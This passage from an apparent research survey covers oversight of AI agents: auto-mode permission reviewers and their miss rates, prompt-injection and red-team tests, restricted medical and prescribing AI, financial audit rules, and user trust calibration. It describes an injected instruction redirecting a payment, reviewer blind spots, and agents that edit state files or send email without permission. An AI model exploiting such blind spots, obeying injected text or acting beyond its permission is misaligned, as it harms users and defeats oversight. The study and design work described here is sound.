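The overall miss rate of 81% has a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Nearly half of the misses were edits to files in the project folder. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the job's state, which had the same effect. Auto mode is built on the assumption that such edits are easy to reverse, which is wrong if another program acts on the file first. The agent would probably make fewer of these edits in a project with working commands.

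Even among the actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. Over all actions, including the edits that skipped review, the miss rate was 77.6% when a request could affect many things at once and 94.4% when it concerned a single object. In sensitive environments, false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. This pattern suggests that the reviewer responded more to signs of danger than to whether the user had authorised the action, which fits Anthropic's explanation of its own misses. But differences in how often the agents edited files could explain part of the change in the miss rate.

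Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because the workloads are so different. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they had already stood out as wrong. AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, and more than half of the changes in it were unauthorised, though some of those would do little damage. The test also dates from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, although edits in the project folder still mostly skip review. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate for everyday coding, but a useful warning to anyone who gives an agent vague instructions on shared systems.

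A check's measured error rate depends on which actions the agent proposes. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to remove this dependence in *Ajar*. In one example, an agent has to update the user's scheduled rent payment after reading a landlord's notice, which contains an injected instruction to redirect a different payment to an attacker. If the agent ignores that instruction, an ordinary test records a success without showing whether the check would have allowed the redirected payment.

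Ajar therefore asks the check directly about actions the agent never proposed. At each step of a task, it presents some calls that the task needs and others that it doesn't. If $E$ is the set of unnecessary calls, $A$ is the set of calls the check allows and $w(c)$ is the weight given to the harm that call $c$ could do, then

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\sum_{c\in E\cap A} w(c)}{\sum_{c\in E} w(c)}.$$

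A needless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible transfer of money has a weight of 27. Suppose a check reviews three needless reads and one such transfer. If it allows only the reads, its leakage is 3/30, or 10%. If it allows only the transfer, it blocks more calls, but its leakage is 27/30, or 90%.

Sharma and colleagues applied this measure to five systems, including auto mode. Two of the five had almost the same leakage, but one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks than the other. A system's leakage also changed with the model making the decisions, and when Ajar repeated the same questions. A designer can't infer leakage from task success or from the number of successful attacks.

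### Commands that conceal their effects

Even a clear request can produce a command whose text doesn't reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project defines "clean", so in another project the same command can delete the source code and its history. Auto mode's reviewer can consider a script that the agent has just written, because the text appears in a tool call, but it doesn't receive the contents of a script that was already in the project.

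Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command and records the files it reads and changes, its attempts to connect to other computers, and its output. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It reduces this record to a report of at most 8 kilobytes.
4. A reviewer model compares the report with the user's request.
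5. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and explains the refusal.

In one case, the agent ran a script that supposedly checked which software packages a project needed. The report showed that the script also read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside addresses, so the reviewer blocked it.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% of runs with the other systems. They also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deleted or overwrote an important file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

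The second benchmark suits Caper particularly well, since the harm is obvious from a command's effects but can't be seen in the command itself. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its results don't measure Anthropic's product. Caper's method also works only for effects that software can undo. A harness can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't send a payment or an email as a test.

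### Tests with deliberate attacks

For its August announcement, Anthropic had the AI safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo shared its successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against them. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the second set are better evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the attacks it had seen.

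Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 hidden scenarios ten times for each model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review was 5.83%.

It's hard to tell from the test how much protection auto mode adds, because only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded with permission checks switched off. Codex's reviewer made a clearer difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. The test also excluded the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. A researcher later got past auto mode's safeguard, so it doesn't stop every attack, despite its perfect score in the test.

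### What each arrangement costs

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its error rates and the cost of harm. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 10 of them harmful, and each harmful action that runs costs $5,000. Suppose also that a person takes about half a minute to check an action, which costs $0.50, and that each false block costs $2 in delay.

If $N$ is the number of actions, $h$ the number of harmful ones, $L$ the cost of each harm, $\beta$ the miss rate, $\varphi$ the false-block rate, $b$ the cost of a false block, $k$ the number of human checks and $c$ the cost of each check, the expected monthly cost is

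$$h\beta L+(N-h)\varphi b+kc.$$

The table uses the testers' catch rate of 13.6% for people and Anthropic's March error rates for the reviewer model. It assumes that people never block a legitimate action and that the reviewer costs nothing to run.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run | Cost of harm | Cost of checks and false blocks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 10 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
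| A person approves everything | 8.64 | $43,200 | $5,000 | $48,200 |
| Reviewer model | 1.7 | $8,500 | $80 | $8,580 |
| Reviewer model, then a person | 1.47 | $7,344 | $5,056 | $12,400 |

Human approval saves barely more than it costs, while the reviewer model removes most of the cost. The total would be about $4,600 if the reviewer's true miss rate were 9% and about $15,100 if it were 30%, both far below the cost of human approval. With AmPermBench's error rates, the total would rise to about $44,500, erasing most of the advantage.

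Adding a routine human check after the reviewer raises the total cost. Among the roughly 9,950 actions that the reviewer allows, 1.7 are harmful. A person who catches 13.6% of those harmful actions saves about $1,160 but costs almost $5,000. The saving may be smaller, because people and the reviewer tend to miss the same things. In the August experiment, people blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, and at that rate the human check would save about $440.

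If each harmful action costs $500,000, the expected loss with the reviewer alone is about $850,000 a month. A routine human check would now pay for itself by reducing the total to about $739,000, but few organisations would accept either figure.

It makes more sense to treat the actions that can do such damage separately. Suppose there are 200 of them a month, including all 10 harmful actions. The organisation could withhold these actions from the agent and pay staff $50 per action to do them, which would cost $10,000 plus the cost of any mistakes the staff make. Or it could let the agent propose them and pay a specialist $50 to examine each one. If the specialist caught 90% of the harmful actions that the reviewer missed, the expected loss would fall to $85,000, and the total including the specialist's pay would be about $95,000.

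Careful review would then be better only if having the agent do the work was worth at least $425 more per action than having staff do it. The calculation also relies on the specialist's 90% catch rate, which is far above what the testers achieved with ordinary prompts, so an organisation would need to measure that rate before relying on it. One Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when the agent is changing live infrastructure.

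## Constrained agents in medicine and finance

In medicine and finance, the law limits which decisions a designer can let an agent make without a person. A licensed clinician normally has to be responsible for a diagnosis, and a lender that refuses credit has to explain why. But a clinician can be legally responsible for a decision without having examined it.

### An AI that asks the questions and a physician who gives the advice

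Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a restricted version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. The restricted version, g-AMIE, may question a patient but may not give individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. It works like this:

1. A dialogue agent asks about the patient's symptoms and history. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it doesn't share, and asks further questions to narrow the list.
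2. A second agent checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply up to three times if necessary.
3. The dialogue agent summarises the conversation, invites corrections, and tells the patient that a physician will review the case.
4. A third agent drafts a clinical note, including a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient.
5. A physician later reads the draft beside the full transcript and edits it. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

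The ban on advice is a policy constraint enforced by a model, so a breach is always possible. The last step is an architectural constraint, since the drafted diagnosis can't reach the patient until a physician sends it. The physician can do this at any time, so nobody has to watch the conversation.

Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every draft without knowing who or what had produced it, and another group of physicians graded the results.

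| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases with definite medical advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Cases where the grader identified no advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality rated favourably after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
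| Message accepted by the reviewing physician | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

(A model graded the first-choice diagnoses. Accepted messages include those the physician edited first.)

g-AMIE did better than both groups on most measures of quality, but the comparison was hard on the clinicians. They had no training in typed consultations under such a limit, and physicians usually learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis as they go. Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, warn against treating the results as a measure of how well clinicians perform in practice.

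### What counts as medical advice

The grader found that g-AMIE never definitely broke its limit on giving advice, but saw at least possible advice in 6 of its 60 cases, compared with 5 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (first two rows of the table).

In one borderline case, a patient reported a blood pressure reading, and g-AMIE replied that a more detailed log would be helpful. In another, a patient had received a laboratory report of a molar pregnancy, an abnormal pregnancy that cannot produce a baby. A nurse practitioner explained the term and said someone should be monitoring the patient's hormone level. One physician clearly broke the limit by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy that they would order blood tests to adjust her medication, before the reviewing physician had confirmed that plan.

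Only one person graded each conversation for advice. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, their agreement was 80%. The difference between 0% and 5% is three cases, so another grader might have found no difference. The physicians' higher rate is more convincing, because they did worse on both measures. Zero definite breaches in 60 cases is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

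A stricter limit wouldn't necessarily make the agent safer. Asking someone to record their blood pressure is useful and carries little risk. The current limit already prevents the agent from answering patients' most pressing question. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. The actors knew not to expect a diagnosis, so we can't tell from the study how a frightened patient would take that answer.

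### What the physicians' review added

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than conducting a full consultation by text. But the consultation time comes from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. g-AMIE's drafts took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' drafts, probably because they were wordier.

Across the three groups, the reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. Many of their edits removed invented details or directed the patient to more urgent care. About 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details, a rate similar to the clinicians'. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. According to Vedadi and colleagues, reviewers consistently corrected such errors, which they could do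 because they had the transcript.

The edits didn't improve the diagnoses overall. In g-AMIE's 60 cases, they made the diagnosis better in about 4 and worse in 13. The independent graders also thought the reviewer had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of these cases.

Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations. An edit can worsen a good first draft more than it can improve it. Reviewers and graders may also have imagined clinics with different tests available, and the reviewers had no training in the task. Some reviewers wanted to contact the patient directly, which the software didn't allow. The study therefore gives good evidence that a physician can keep control of the final message, but little that this control improves the diagnosis.

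### Studies with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic in 2025. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell them about possible diagnoses, with a disclaimer, while a physician watched every conversation live. The study tested a looser limit on the agent with much more expensive supervision.

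The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up three times: to rule out an emergency by asking about symptoms, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the study left out pregnancy and mental health, so its patients were at lower risk than the clinic's patients as a whole.

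AMIE included the eventual diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. Graders found its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the physicians', but less practical and cost-effective. Neither the patients nor the physicians saw AMIE's plans during the study.

In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, the clinicians who later saw these patients reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. This did little harm, because the appointment went ahead as it would have without AMIE. In g-AMIE's design, however, the patient would have to wait for advice until a clinician read the draft.

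A larger study offered three chatbots to 5,960 adults in the United States through Google's health app to help them prepare for a visit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports that clinicians rated two specialised agents as more comprehensive than a minimally instructed chatbot and all three as similarly safe. The study did not test whether a physician's later review makes an AI's diagnosis safe to send.

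### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has let AI systems decide whether to refill prescriptions, a decision that clinicians normally make. A state office can suspend particular rules for a company while the company tests a product. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

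Utah's first pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers prescription renewals. Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the second began in October and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. Sunil reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) that it will run for a year.

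| | Doctronic | Nolla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI may do | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days | Issue a first prescription for acne |
| Permitted drugs | About 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances | A short list of treatments applied to the skin |
| First stage | A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
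| Second stage | A clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient |
| Third stage | Clinicians check random samples | A physician checks a weekly sample |

The drug lists are design limits that matter as much as the physicians' reviews. Nolla's AI has no earlier clinician's decision to rely on, but a wrongly chosen acne cream is usually less dangerous than a wrong blood pressure drug. Doctronic's list is much longer and includes psychiatric drugs, but its AI can only continue, unchanged, a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

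Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. The table's description of the second stage comes from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that stage as a check of only 10% of cases. About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage.

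### Results from the renewal pilot

Utah has published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these escalations too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that caution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

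For every 1,000 requests, these percentages imply the following:

| | AI recommended renewal | AI passed the case to a physician | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician thought renewal could go ahead | 655 | 87 | 742 |
| Physician thought the case needed more attention | 65 | 193 | 258 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

If the first physician's judgement is the standard, the AI missed 65 of the 258 cases that needed more attention, or about 25%. It also held back 87 of the 742 routine renewals, a false-block rate of about 12%. The 91% agreement rate sounds better than these error rates because most requests were routine.

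A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. Counting those renewals as correct raises agreement to 97% and lowers the miss rate to about 10%. But this second review could only improve the AI's score. The published accounts don't describe a second review of the renewals the first physician had approved, some of which might also have raised doubts.

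The physicians worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have overlooked a question it never asked. The state has begun an independent review. Around the third month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. An outside team had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

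Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now holds back. Unless the AI also gets better information, such as recent laboratory results, tuning it this way would probably approve more cases that need a physician.

### The dispute over who is deciding

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after the state had made the agreement. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because the patient may have new side effects or need a different dose.

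The state refused, mainly because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable answer for the first stage, provided the physicians don't develop approval fatigue. It doesn't justify the second stage, in which a patient may already have taken the drug by the time a clinician reads the case, or the third, in which no clinician will read most of the cases the AI approves. The state has to justify those stages with the results from the first, so it matters who judged those results and how.

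The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also protects clinicians who don't make the decision. Under it, the licensing division won't discipline a clinician who relies on the AI, has had no direct contact with the patient, and takes part "solely by being the named prescriber". A renewal could therefore carry the name of someone who has never looked at it. The protection is understandable, since punishing people for decisions they didn't make would be unfair, but the name on such a prescription no longer identifies who made the decision.

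Injured patients can still sue Doctronic. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for their injuries. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement offers some protection by allowing the AI to renew only listed drugs and requiring the state office to approve changes to the plan in writing. Doctronic initially left out all injectable drugs for safety and hopes to add some later.

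### What financial rules demand

Financial regulation puts more weight on reconstructing a decision afterwards. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe three kinds of control that mattered for agents they deployed to check the identities of new customers for a consumer credit product.

**Audit records.** A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it used. If one agent retrieves documents, another interprets them and a third combines the results, the lender has to know which document affected which outcome. Guda and colleagues found that their system logged its tool calls, but nobody could trace them to individual customers' cases. No agent framework they used could produce an adequate record by itself, so they needed extra software to record the messages between agents.

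These records can also reveal errors that an attack test would miss. An internal audit found that the agents' document store still held an outdated policy, so the agents kept demanding checks that customers no longer needed. Each agent may have correctly followed the policy it retrieved.

The agents ran under accounts with far more permissions than their tasks required, because the company had designed its access system on the assumption that every user was an employee with a job description. Auditors count this as a failure of least access even if nobody misuses the permissions.

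In the European Union, data protection law generally gives people a right not to face decisions with serious effects that are based only on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when a customer consents, but the company must still let the customer ask for a person to step in. US rules are less specific about human decisions. In April 2026, American bank regulators revised their main guidance on managing model risk but explicitly excluded generative AI and agents.

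The controls required engineering time, extra record-keeping and work by auditors. Even with them, the agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, while manual processing had taken several days. This comparison is with manual work, so it doesn't show how much faster the same agents would have been without the controls.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act counts most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many medical devices. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

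Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, although two people must normally confirm a match when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. An agent could handle most cases alone and still comply, as long as someone can actually intervene. Guda and colleagues conclude that an agent that no one has the power to stop fails Article 14, even if nothing goes wrong.

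Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a company's deadlines depend on the amended text.

### When eight cases are too few

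An agent that handles routine cases alone must recognise which cases to pass to a person. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) presents REGLLM, a system for measuring and training this ability. Its agent receives questions about British financial rules and can search the rules, cite one, give an answer, or escalate to a qualified person. Sarkar designed about a quarter of the questions to need escalation, such as requests for a guarantee or questions about a rule that doesn't exist.

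If an answer cites no rule, ordinary software also blocks it and sends the question to a person. In a test of 12 questions with a very simple agent, this check raised the share of necessary escalations that were made from zero to 67% and cut unsafe actions from 33% to 8%.

Sarkar then ran two pilots with a small language model, using the same eight questions and nominally the same settings. The table shows the share of necessary escalations that the model made.

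| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 100% | 50% |
| After training on better answers | 50% | 100% |

The first run suggests that the training made the agent less willing to escalate, but the second suggests the opposite. A quarter of the eight questions needed escalation, so each percentage is probably based on only two questions, and a single changed response accounts for the whole difference. An agent that escalated such questions at random half the time would get both right in a quarter of runs. Sarkar suspects that small differences in hardware and software changed the responses. A second kind of training, meant to teach escalation directly, had no measurable effect.

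The software check never intervened in either pilot, because the model cited a rule whenever it answered. The check could detect a citation, but not whether the agent should have answered. Sarkar also wrote the correct decisions from templates, without a compliance professional, so even a much larger test of this kind would need better labels.

### What happens if nobody acts

A useful way to compare these arrangements is to ask what happens when the responsible person does nothing.

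| Arrangement | When the person can decide | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g-AMIE | Before the patient receives advice | The patient gets no advice |
| First stage of both Utah pilots | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | The patient gets no prescription |
| Second stage of both Utah pilots | After the AI has issued the prescription | The prescription stands |
| Third stage of both Utah pilots | After the fact, and only in sampled cases | The prescription stands |
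| Minimum under Article 14 | Whenever the overseer chooses to intervene | The system carries on |

Only the first two arrangements require a person to decide every case, and they are also the most expensive and cause the most delay. In the later stages, the physician becomes an auditor, who can discover a kind of mistake the AI is making and have it corrected, but usually can't protect the patient whose case revealed it. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it is harder to justify for a heart drug, where one wrong renewal could do lasting damage before anyone reads the case.

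Reviewers who are required to make a decision may not make it carefully. g-AMIE's reviewers rewrote many drafts and Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, which suggests some real judgement. But neither result shows how many dangerous drafts they would catch. Utah could measure this before it ends the first stage by planting test cases of the kind Mitchell and colleagues suggest, such as invented requests with a new drug interaction.

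## Deciding when users' trust is warranted

Users have to decide how much of an agent's work to check. Checking all of it catches more errors but uses up much of the time the agent saves. The right amount depends on how reliable the agent is at the task, which users often misjudge.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on the agent despite the risk that it will fail. *Trustworthiness* is how competent and reliable the agent is at the task. *Reliance* is what the user does, such as sending the agent's draft without reading it. A manager may distrust the HR assistant and still rely on it because there is no time to check its payments.

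*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) uses a definition from Jacovi and colleagues, in which trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust can therefore be accurate without being warranted. Suppose a manager trusts the HR assistant because it writes well, and it also happens to get 99% of payments right. If an update caused more payment errors but left the writing unchanged, the manager would still trust it.

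Under this definition, researchers can test whether users' trust is warranted by changing how dependable the system is and measuring whether users' reliance changes accordingly. In this hypothetical example, two managers use a good and a bad version of the same assistant.

| | Version that is right 95% of the time | Version that is right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments the first manager accepts unchecked | 90% | 40% |
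| Payments the second manager accepts unchecked | 90% | 88% |

Both managers behave the same way with the good version, but only the first relies on it less when the quality drops. Researchers can't distinguish the two managers in a study that gives everyone the same version.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Benk and Sokol argue that the field treats calibration as the goal even where it makes little sense. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail asks an AI tool which way to go. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance but should have asked which path was safer.

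According to Benk and Sokol, calibration requires a known right answer, a standard that stays the same while the person works with the AI, and a settled list of goals and options. Many real decisions lack all of these. An AI tool may change what its user wants, which also changes the standard for judging the tool's advice. Benk and Sokol would rather study how people and AI systems work out the goals, options and uncertainties together.

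Benk and Sokol also report the reply that calibration only needs a better formal definition. Guo and colleagues (2024) use statistical decision theory to calculate how much a person should rely on an AI. Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that experiments without such a framework can describe what people do but can't rigorously show whether they decided well. Benk and Sokol answer that the calculation works only after someone has settled the goals and options.

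The objection limits where the test applies but doesn't defeat it, and Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems. An agent's job often includes both well-defined problems and ones that aren't. There is a definite answer to whether $500 reached the Sarah the manager named, so it makes sense to ask whether the manager's trust matches the assistant's record on payments. But a perfect payment record is no reason to let the assistant decide whether Sarah deserves a bonus, because that problem isn't well defined.

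### How far beliefs follow performance

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the test. In it, 240 people used a simulated assistant to find grammatical errors, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures. The assistant's scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten items. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next item right.

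People delegated more when they believed the assistant was more accurate, and they delegated least on grammar, where it was always worst. Reliance therefore followed dependability to some extent. But participants may have delegated less grammar because they felt more able to do it themselves, not because the assistant was bad at it.

Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Suppose someone starts with a belief $m$ about the assistant's accuracy, and that this belief carries as much weight as $n_0$ earlier observations. After the first answer, Bayes' rule changes the belief by

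$$\frac{f-m}{n_0+1},$$

where $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 60%, with the weight of nine observations, should drop 6 points to 54% after a wrong answer. At the rate Biswas and colleagues measured, that person would drop only about 3 points.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the assistant started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as irrational. That seems too strict, because the same system did all three tasks, and users could reasonably infer something about its performance on one from its performance on another. Carryover is still a problem for agents with many abilities, since users may trust an assistant with payments more than they should because it writes good emails.

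Participants saw the right answer every time, which users of agents rarely do. Outside the laboratory, beliefs probably follow performance less closely.

### Trust, confidence and the quality of the work

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals at a large technology company who had 30 minutes with a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that didn't record who had left. Participants who trusted the agent more before the session tended to be more confident in the output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but trust had no clear relationship with how complete or valid their work was.

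Because the data lacked the key fact, participants had to create a substitute for it. The agent tended to build this substitute from the same data it then used to make predictions, so the model looked accurate without predicting anything useful. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of them noticed it, including four experts in data analysis.

Participants' statements about delegation predicted their behaviour poorly. Seven of the 12 novices stayed less involved than they had said they would, and none stayed more involved. They had been describing their usual work, which may explain part of the gap. People who stayed more involved understood the result better but finished less of the work; one designer handed in a complete analysis but could not explain any of it.

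Everyone used the same agent, so the study can't show whether trust would fall with a worse one. With only 20 people, it could also have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. But it gives designers a good reason not to treat a user's confidence as evidence that the work is sound.

People who are required to check an AI system's work may still be willing to trust it without checking. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and requires their approval at several stages. After using it for about 15 minutes, 22 of 63 participants (35%) rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5. Another 22 were neutral, and 19 gave a low rating.

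Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as a willingness to accept unchecked output. The study didn't test whether those 22 people would skip the checks or measure how accurate the summaries were, so it's unclear whether their trust was warranted. Participants who trusted the system more also expected it to save them more time, though none had completed a full review. Both answers may partly reflect their general attitude to AI. Islam and colleagues suggest making approval more demanding where an error matters most, for example by requiring the user to open a cited source.

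### Regret about what an agent did

Users also care whether an agent had permission to act. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students delegated five tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, send messages and run commands. These are their average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
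| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students raised this as a concern. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected a chance to review it. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

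Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, or regret that the agent acted without permission even though it did the job well. The students' comments support the idea, but the ratings are less clear. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lower trust may come from a worse result. All students did the tasks in the same order, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, including that it would go to another person and could not be recalled.

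These students distinguished sharply between tasks, while the participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues carried their beliefs from one task to the next. The results are compatible, because a user can have one general opinion of an agent's competence and still want control over particular actions. The students wanted a preview, but this doesn't show that they would catch a bad email in it. Pochampally and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether confirmation prompts improve calibration.

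### Whether visible constraints help

None of these experiments compares users who are shown an agent's constraints with users who aren't, to test whether seeing the constraints helps people rely on the agent more accurately.

The closest evidence concerns a model's limitations. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous to 418 people in the UK. Some participants saw no example predictions beforehand, while others saw confident ones, uncertain ones or both. A final group also learned that blurring or rotating an image could greatly change the prediction.

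The warning had small and inconsistent effects. Ventura and colleagues compared participants' trust with six measures of the system's performance. The group that saw the warning differed from the group without examples on only three of the six. On average, the introduction a participant received explained about 3% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched performance.

Participants' trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues think the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, but only about 6% of the variation in trust ratings. Part of the 31% arises because calibration is measured as the gap between trust and performance, so if the system performs better on one set of cases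 than on another, the gap changes even when everyone's trust stays the same.

A visible sign of checking can also raise users' confidence without improving their judgment. The green ticks in the redesigned web-browsing agent may have had this effect when users accepted wrong answers.

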